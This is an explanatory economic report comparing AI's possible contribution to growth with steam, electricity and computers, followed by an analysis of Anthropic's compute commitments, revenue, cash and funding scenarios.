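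That calculation does not use the addressable market. Both revenue figures are less than 0.5% of $40 trillion, yet the shares would be a worse investment than a government bond at one and a very good investment at the other.

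## AI compared with industrialization, electricity and the internet

Checking the comparison that Reuters reported requires a common measure of each technology's effect, usually the percentage points it added to yearly economic growth. This measure leaves out a great deal, such as how electric light changed people's evenings. But economic historians have estimated it for steam, electricity and computers, and economists forecast AI's effect in much the same unit.

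### Growth accounting

Economists call the method growth accounting. It starts from this equation:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share of income × growth of labor) + growth of total factor productivity

Capital here means machines, buildings and software. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of growth that extra capital and labor do not explain. It comes from better technology and better ways of organizing work.

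Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital by 4% and its hours of work by 1%. Owners of capital receive 40% of the country's income and workers 60%. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth (0.4 × 4) and labor for 0.6 (0.6 × 1). The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used an extended version of growth accounting to isolate the contribution of single technologies. He added up three things. The first is growth in the stock of the technology's equipment, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment earns. The second is TFP growth in the industry that supplies the technology, multiplied by that industry's share of output. The third is spillovers, which are productivity gains among users beyond what they pay for, such as gains from rearranging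 a factory.

If income from robots makes up 2% of the imaginary country's income and the number of robots grows by 20%, they add 0.4 percentage points to growth. If robot makers produce 1% of the country's output and their TFP grows by 10%, they add another 0.1 points. Robots then account for half a point of the 3% growth, before any spillovers.

A technology can improve very quickly and barely affect national growth while its share of the economy is small. The stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 28.8% a year between 1974 and 1990, but it earned only about 1% of income, so it added just 0.29 percentage points to annual growth.

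Crafts warns that these are gross figures. Without railways, Britain would have spent the money on something else, perhaps more canals, and the method doesn't subtract the gains from that spending. On the other hand, many estimates leave out spillovers, which are hard to measure.

### Steam and British industrialization

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, when railways supplied about two-thirds of it. Steam's main effect on growth began about 80 years after Watt's patent.

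Steam power spread slowly because water power stayed cheaper for many users. In 1830 steam and water supplied equal amounts of power in Britain. Watt's low-pressure engine burned about two and a half times as much coal per unit of power as the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

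The estimates from 2003 leave out spillovers. In 2001, Crafts looked for an upper limit by crediting steam with all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That adds 0.22 percentage points a year, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

But industrialization was much more than steam. Inventors designed the famous textile machines of the 18th century for other sources of power, and factories, canals and better ironmaking mattered too. The sentence from Reuters mentions industrialization, so steam alone is too low a standard for the comparison.

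A better measure comes from the growth accounts for the whole British economy in Crafts's 2003 paper. Subtracting labor growth from output growth shows that output per worker hardly grew between 1760 and 1780. It grew by about 0.4% a year over the next half-century, and by nearly 1.2% a year from 1831 to 1899. By this measure, industrialization added about 1.15 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker for almost 70 years. That figure is generous, because it includes the effects of everything that raised output per worker in the period.

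### Electricity in factories

Electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, according to Crafts. Its contribution was largest in the 1920s, at 0.98 points a year, but would have been about 0.3 without spillovers from reorganized factories.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the ones that needed the most power had to stand nearest the engine. At first, many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work passed through them and put up lighter, cheaper buildings.

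TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright found that TFP growth rose more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely. Their results imply that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing was roughly 30% of the economy, so Crafts counts this as 0.7 points of national growth, assuming that offices and shops gained nothing from reorganizing.

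Electricity's boost to productivity arrived about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. David's *Computer and Dynamo* used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity when he wrote it. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Firms had to learn what the new technology was good for and rebuild around it, and they had little reason to scrap factories that still worked.

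### Computers and the internet

The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It began to show in those statistics in 1995, about 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor. The boom lasted until 2004, with American labor productivity, meaning output per hour of work, growing by 3.06% a year. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) attribute 1.50 percentage points of that annual growth to information technology, compared with 0.77 points over the previous two decades and 0.64 from 2004 to 2012.

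The 1.50-point figure leaves out spillovers, which may have been large. TFP growth outside the industries that make information technology rose from 0.13 to 0.90 points a year when the boom began. If computers and the internet caused that whole increase, their contribution was 2.27 points rather than 1.50.

The internet's contribution cannot be isolated precisely. Communication equipment accounts for 0.20 of the 1.50 points, which is best read as a minimum because the internet also gave firms a reason to buy computers and software.

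Computers have a statistical advantage over the older technologies because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. A machine twice as fast therefore counts as more than one machine, while nobody has comparable price data for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raised computing's measured contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. Without it, computing's contribution in that period would fall to about electricity's level in 1899–1929, still well above steam's.

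### How much AI would have to add

The table converts each yearly contribution into the total percentage by which the technology had raised output or output per worker by the end of the period.

| Precedent | Period | Points of growth a year | Years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam at its peak | 1850–70 | 0.38 | 20 | 8% |
| Steam, longer period | 1830–1910 | 0.25 | 80 | 22% |
| Electricity at its peak | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 10 | 10% |
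| Electricity, longer period | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 30 | 18% |
| Computers and the internet at their peak | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 9 | 14% |
| Computers and the internet, longer period | 1974–2012 | 0.92 | 38 | 42% |
| British industrialization as a whole | 1831–99 | about 1.15 | 68 | about 120% |

AI would have to add more than 0.38 points a year for 20 years to exceed steam at its peak. It would have to add more than 0.56 points a year for 30 years, or about one point a year for a decade, to exceed electricity. Exceeding the computer boom would require more than 1.5 points a year for nine years, and exceeding industrialization would require more than 1.15 points a year for almost 70 years.

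AI could also match industrialization's 120% gain sooner by adding more to growth each year. That would take about 40 years at two extra percentage points a year, and a little over eight years at ten.

The claim that AI will be bigger than its predecessors could refer to the pace of its gains or to their total. If AI added two percentage points to annual growth for a decade and then stopped, its pace would be a record. But its total gain would be 22%, the same as steam's over 80 years and far below industrialization's.

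### Productivity in 2026

American productivity has been growing well. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that labor productivity outside farming grew at an annualized 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest rate since 2020. But a single quarter is weak evidence. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, and productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

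Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That is slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947 and well below the 3.06% of the computer boom. Even if AI had caused the whole increase of 0.8 percentage points, its contribution to growth would be smaller than electricity's in the 1920s.

AI almost certainly did not cause the whole improvement, since about three of those seven years came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Federal Reserve Board economists, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. The economists note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in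 June, before the strong third quarter. They do expect AI's effects on productivity to become large and lasting.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a point to productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng's (2026) Yicai article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release, AI has added about 0.14 points a year. That is more than steam added a year between 1800 and 1830, but less than it added a year in the next two decades.

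Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more skeptical in the same article. By his calculations, TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and TFP growth in 2026 was negative on data available by July. Third-quarter data have since made his 2026 figure look too low, but his point about the earlier years still holds.

AI's effect is easier to see in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy overall. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. The sector is only about a twentieth of the American economy, so ten extra percentage points of growth there would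 add about half a point nationally.

Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though AI's effect on productivity is not clear in national data. Managers have an incentive to say their AI spending is paying off, so such remarks are weaker evidence than output per hour.

Furman's description of firms resembles the history of electric factories. Some firms are less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet seen results. Most firms have not adopted it widely. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. If the others catch up, national productivity will rise even without better models.

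AI's small effect so far is therefore poor evidence that its effect will stay small, because steam and electricity also had small effects at this stage or later. It isn't evidence of a coming boom either, since technologies that never have a large effect also start with a small one.

Spending on data centers raises GDP during construction, much as building a stadium does, whether or not anyone later becomes more productive. Furman thinks AI still affects the American economy mainly through this spending.

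### Forecasts from 0.07 to 4.6 points a year

The best-known low forecast came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula with different inputs and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs alongside those of a newer paper from Anthropic.

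Acemoglu's formula multiplies four numbers to get 0.66%. He assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, that firms would profit from using it on 23% of those, and that it would cut the cost of each by 27%. The fourth number, 53.5%, adjusts for labor's share of the value produced.

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times larger than Acemoglu's because the formula multiplies three differences that each look modest. Their share of affected tasks is three times his, their share of profitable uses is about twice his, and their cost saving is one and a half times his.

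*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute published in September, describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. Compared with a world without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% larger in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The last row of the table spreads those gains over six years, the period that the MIT Stone Center uses for the TFP figures.

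| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, modest | Anthropic, substantial | Anthropic, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
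| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
| Extra GDP growth, points a year | – | – | 0.26 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI raises TFP by about as much in total as Acemoglu forecasts, but in six years instead of ten.

The historical figures include the effect of extra capital, so the GDP row is the fairer comparison. In the modest scenario, AI adds less each year than steam did at its peak. In the substantial scenario, it adds more than electricity did in the 1920s but no more than computers did during their boom. In the extreme scenario, it adds about three times as much each year as computers and the internet did at their peak.

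The totals are less impressive because they cover only six years. Even the extreme scenario's 32% is less than information technology added over 38 years. But growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year, according to Bao (2026) in *Anthropic又发文*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If growth continued at that rate after 2030, AI's total would pass industrialization's 120% about four years later.

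Bao also reports that in the modest scenario, AI's economic influence resembles the spread of the internet. This comparison holds only if one credits the internet with little more than the contribution of communication equipment, 0.20 points a year, which is far below the 1.50 for information technology as a whole.

In Anthropic's scenarios, GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP. If the same ratio held for the 2024 forecasts, Aghion and Bunel's would imply about 1.7 points of GDP growth a year, slightly above the figure for the computer boom, and Acemoglu's would still imply less than 0.2. This conversion is crude, but comparing a TFP forecast directly with the historical record makes AI's effect look smaller than the forecasters intended.

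Two other forecasts fall in the upper middle of the range. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. One extra point would put AI level with electricity in the 1920s. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a higher estimate at Harvard in September. He said that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 points a year to labor productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over a decade (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*).

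McCrory's estimated gain of 1.8 points would be faster and last longer than the gain from the computer boom. He bases the estimate on the time Claude's users save on their tasks. Those users chose Claude for work it does well, and they tend to be highly paid and skilled, so other workers may save less. Saved time also adds to output only if someone uses it to produce something.

Anthropic's economists present the scenarios as possibilities, and McCrory told Axios that they are "not predetermined". In August, the company asked more than 10,000 Americans what they expected. Bao writes that their answers came closest to the substantial scenario, in which GDP is 10% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

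Only the extreme scenario would clearly justify the ranking Reuters reported, and that scenario usually requires AI that improves itself and firms that adopt AI quickly.

### AI that does research

Estimates of AI's economic effects based on earlier technologies may be too low, mainly because AI can work on its own successors and on inventions in other fields. A steam engine, by contrast, could pump water out of a mine but could not help anyone design a better engine.

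Crafts (2021), whose figures for steam are so low, still thinks AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution, because it may make research and development more productive. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, he argues that the essence of the first industrial revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which did little for productivity in the short run but sped up technological progress in the long run. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) makes the same case.

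Carollo and colleagues think AI already speeds up research. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither is a product counted in GDP, and their economic value depends on what people build with them.

Anthropic's business plan depends most on research into AI itself, since the company says in its filing that each Claude model helps build the next. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

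On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. This is the best evidence available that the loop has begun to work, but outsiders can't check it fully. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

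Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This statement was therefore more cautious than METR's finding.

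Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one recent model's unusually good score to more compute and organizational investment. At the end of November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

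Google DeepMind's two statements can both be true if AI research is getting harder, because even a lot of help from AI may then only keep progress at its old pace.

Progress will keep accelerating only if AI speeds up research by more than each advance adds to the difficulty of the next. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to double its models' ability, and each doubling makes its research twice as fast. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the next will arrive in nine months and the one after that in less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the next will take 18 months and the following one 27, even though AI is helping more each time. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is nearer to the first case for now, but a single doubling in pace can't show how long that will last.

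### The tasks that stay slow

Faster progress in AI models also doesn't translate directly into faster economic growth. The standard explanation comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argue that when an economy needs many different tasks done, the essential tasks that are hard to improve limit its growth, however good it becomes at the others.

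In a hypothetical economy where every product takes ten hours of work, 1,000 hours of labor make 100 products. If AI takes over five of those ten hours and makes that work free and instant, while people do the other five no faster than before, each product takes five hours of labor. The same 1,000 hours then make 200 products.

Output has doubled, but improving AI at its half of the work can't raise it further. Even if the next model is a thousand times better, the economy still makes 200 products, because people still need five hours for each one.

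If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). When half of the work is affected, a tenfold speedup multiplies output by 1.82 and a hundredfold speedup multiplies it by 1.98, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup.

The doubling would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it took ten years, and about 2.3 if it took 30. Either would be a larger boost than the computer boom's. The total gain of 100% would be far larger than electricity's or information technology's, but slightly short of industrialization's 120%. To match industrialization, AI would have to make about 55% of all work free. The bottleneck argument is a good one against forecasts of endless explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out the comparison that Reuters reported.

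The example assumes that buyers can't replace slow work with free work. This is often realistic, since a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses. If buyers could easily switch to the products that AI makes cheap, the limit would be looser. Aghion, Jones and Jones get their result when the two kinds of work are poor substitutes. The slow work then takes up a growing share of spending in the economy because everything else has become so cheap.

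The best answer to the argument is that the slow half could speed up too. If AI or robots later took over half of the remaining five hours, output would double again, as it would each time the remaining work halved. For an economy to grow by 10% a year this way, the labor needed for each product would have to halve about every seven years, or about every four years for 20% growth.

Amodei's view that AI is becoming a general substitute for labor is a prediction. AI has advanced fastest in work that people do on computers. Automating nursing, construction and repairs would require robots, clinical trials take years because patients need time to respond, and some customers will pay extra to deal with a person. Furman made a similar point to McCrory at Harvard, saying that the parts of the economy that are hard to automate could limit the total gain. He still thought 1.8 extra points a year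 was enough to make governments rethink their budget forecasts.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The typical respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they differed on what very capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. The two camps overlap. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the bottleneck paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, including the extreme one.

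The same arithmetic applies inside an AI laboratory. If researchers spend half a project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that writes code instantly can at most double their pace. After that, they can go faster only by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once, which takes more chips.

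## How the vision supports the computing commitments

As of 10 November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for compute. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so the contracts make sense only if Anthropic expects to become much larger.

The vision gives a reason Anthropic might need all the computing capacity it has committed to. If AI can do much of the world's office work, demand for it will be vast. Customers will favor the best models, and better models take more compute. Data centers take years to build, so Anthropic has to reserve capacity long before it knows how much customers will buy. If it reserves too little, it will lose customers to a rival that reserved more.

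### Where Anthropic makes the argument

Anthropic points to the $40 trillion that knowledge workers earn as evidence of the size of demand. Its own sales are better evidence. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

Anthropic writes in its October filing that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and competes for it with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies". Forlini (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Self-improvement, which Mowshowitz considers the core of the business plan, also needs compute.

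Amodei explained the timing problem at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it arranges too little, it could lose customers to competitors, and if it arranges too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

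That rule is only as reliable as Anthropic's forecasts. Amodei described it before Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts, including those with Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceX from May onward. It is unclear whether the total commitments still fit a 10th-percentile scenario.

### What Anthropic's customers have promised

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned. By Fortune's count, it owed suppliers about 40 times that amount under contracts it couldn't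 cancel.

To generate the cash for its computing commitments, Anthropic writes in the filing, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". But it expects its growth rate to decline. To help cover these commitments, it has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

### Why the totals differ

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic listed individual contracts in its October filing but left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include.

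| Total | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft, reported 28 September | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations |
| $542–567 billion | Public filing, 26 October (Forlini) | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for chips from 2028 |
| $630 billion | Public filing, 26 October (Tully) | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| up to $750 billion | Public filing, 26 October (Kahn) | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus chip leases |
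| about $800 billion | Public filing, 26 October (Parekh, Mowshowitz) | Commitments added up by partner |
| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, 2 November | Anthropic's own total |
| $900.9 billion | Amended filing, 10 November | Anthropic's own total, updated |

The draft's $518 billion covers several years, as the original Reuters wording indicates. It is about 71 times the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Of the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's November schedule, only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

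The draft probably leaves out some later contracts. Anthropic was still signing with SpaceX in October and began leasing equipment for its own data centers only around the end of September.

The $417 billion in the second row is probably the total of contracts signed after 31 December 2025, because Anthropic signed most of its big contracts during 2026. Forlini describes it as a deal signed on 31 December.

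Tully's $630 billion is close to the sum of two other counts. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and Parekh counts about $161 billion of leases on Google chips, for a total of about $636 billion. Tully's seven contracts are therefore probably those with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more Google chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Those purchases bring the total to between $761 billion and $786 billion, close to the analysts' $800 billion.

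Anthropic gave the missing total, $895.4 billion, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This figure covers more contracts than the journalists' counts but leaves out payments with no fixed value. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates those payments at another $150 billion to $175 billion. Including them brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

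Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. In the November amendment, Anthropic says that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site. The remaining 76%, about $682 billion, is subject to neither.

### The contracts

| Partner | Period | Amount | Main terms |
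|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Five-year leases | about $161 billion | Systems built on Google's AI chips |
| Google Cloud | April 2026 to July 2033 | at least $121.3 billion ($114.5 billion in the October filing) | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | 2026 to 2029 | up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | at least $110.0 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
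| Microsoft | November 2026 to mid-2033 | at least $44.9 billion | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nscale, Lambda and others | various | about $85 billion | The remainder of Kahn's cloud count |
| Google and other providers | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion, estimated | Outside Anthropic's own total |

Anthropic's firmest computing commitments are to the three large cloud companies. It owes them minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", and can end a contract outright only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads the minimums evenly over each contract and calculates a combined total of about $34 billion a year.

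Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. This is Anthropic's largest yearly expense for compute and the easiest to end, but SpaceX can end the contracts too, and its xAI business competes with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) warns in *Anthropic, Amended* that the SpaceX capacity could disappear before its replacement arrives. Some of the replacement depends on suppliers who still have to borrow the money to build it.

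Anthropic will probably pay more than the $69.8 billion that the 2 November amendment lists as due in the year to September 2027 if it keeps its SpaceX capacity all year. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that amount to longer-term contracts with the other suppliers. If most of the remaining $24 billion is for SpaceX, it would cover less than eight months at the full rate, which is roughly the time until both SpaceX contracts can end.

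### From renting capacity to equipping data centers

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly rented compute from cloud companies, which bought the chips, installed them and ran the buildings. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it is taking over more of that work. Partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic pays for the equipment inside. Tully puts that equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the plan to provide a growing share of its compute and to bring "long-term economic advantages".

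One advantage is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in the filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage, and could learn about its business from what it orders. Anthropic has also built software that moves work among four makes of chip, so it can switch suppliers more easily. Independence may also save money, since a cloud company adds its own profit to the price of the chips it rents out.

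In exchange, Anthropic takes on more of the risk. If better chips appear in two years, Anthropic will still owe three more years of rent on the old ones, while a customer renting by the month can switch. Anthropic also still depends partly on Google, because the leased systems use tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs.

Forlini gives the rent for Anthropic Direct as $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. This may be the same obligation as Parekh's $161 billion. Repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly installments would cost about $161 billion at 9% interest, the rate Broadcom charges Anthropic on a related loan. Rijo (2026) describes that loan in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the chip rent, and interest will be added to the balance instead of paid in cash.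 If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

### Compute cost per dollar of revenue

The best evidence for the spending is the revenue Anthropic's earlier compute has produced. Between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while its revenue grew about 31-fold. Its compute cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.51 to 48 cents.

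This record answers part of Gruber's criticism of the draft. He argued in September that Anthropic's revenue was rising because it sold compute at a loss. Anthropic did spend about $1.60 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 its revenue exceeded its compute spending. According to Zinner, Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. When the cost of capacity is largely fixed, the cost per dollar of revenue falls as a company gains customers and rises as it loses them.

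The ratio worsened to 58 cents in the third quarter, as revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter and compute costs rose 77%. About half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic ran short and paid extra, which supports the case for reserving early but also means that the quarter's revenue growth was expensive.

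The ratio combines compute for customers with compute for research, so it doesn't show what Anthropic earns on each sale. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing for research cost several times as much. Anthropic could in principle make a large profit by training fewer new models, but by its own account of the competition, it would then lose its customers.

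### The bill beside revenue, cash and $40 trillion

Anthropic puts its market at $40 trillion, which is large enough to make almost any bill look small. The analysts' $800 billion, spread evenly over ten years, comes to $80 billion a year, or 0.2% of that market.

But Anthropic can't pay its suppliers with the wages that knowledge workers earn. The same $80 billion is 118% of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If AI did a tenth of all knowledge work at a tenth of the wage, all AI sellers together would take in $400 billion, and $80 billion would be a fifth of that.

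The payments are also uneven. After the first year's $70.7 billion, Anthropic expects to incur another $381 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. If compute kept costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $202 billion in yearly revenue to cover that. This is close to the nearly $200 billion in yearly sales it was reportedly aiming for by about 2030. Anthropic seems to have signed contracts to match its sales target, which looks modest next to the much larger market figure.

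Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and Parekh gives $131.7 billion for the end of June. The higher figure is better supported, since Sean found $131.9 billion at the end of September, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments.

The share sale added roughly $117 billion. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, reports net proceeds of about $78.8 billion from the main offering and $26.0 billion from a private placement. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had also bought all 147 million extra shares offered to them, which brought in about $12 billion more. The proceeds and the September balance total about $250 billion, enough for Anthropic to meet the scheduled payments for about two and a half years if it had no revenue and no other costs.

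### If revenue stopped growing

Suppose that Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level, perhaps because rivals match its models and force it to cut prices as fast as use grows. Suppose also that its other costs, such as staff and marketing, stay at about $23 billion a year, excluding a one-time donation charge, and that it rents no more short-term compute because it has more capacity than it needs.

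| Billions of dollars | Year to September 2027 | Yearly average, October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Committed compute | 71 | 117 |
| Other costs | 23 | 23 |
| Shortfall | 26 | 72 |

The shortfalls would total about $260 billion by the end of 2030, so the $250 billion would run out in the last months of that year. Interest on the cash would make it last a few months longer. Anthropic would still owe about $450 billion for the years after 2030.

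Anthropic would act long before then. It could cut staff, sell more shares, or ask its suppliers for easier terms, and the suppliers that own Anthropic shares would have a reason to agree. It could also borrow from those suppliers, but not all of that money would be available when needed. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can defer the part that depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic would be most likely to miss during a stall. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on milestones for compute capacity.

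In the example, Anthropic would avoid the shortfall if, from late 2027, it had revenue of about $140 billion a year to cover its committed compute and other costs. That is slightly more than twice its third-quarter rate, and revenue growing at the third quarter's pace would reach it in two more quarters. Anthropic's costs would presumably rise as it grew, so the true figure is higher, but still well under 1% of $40 trillion.

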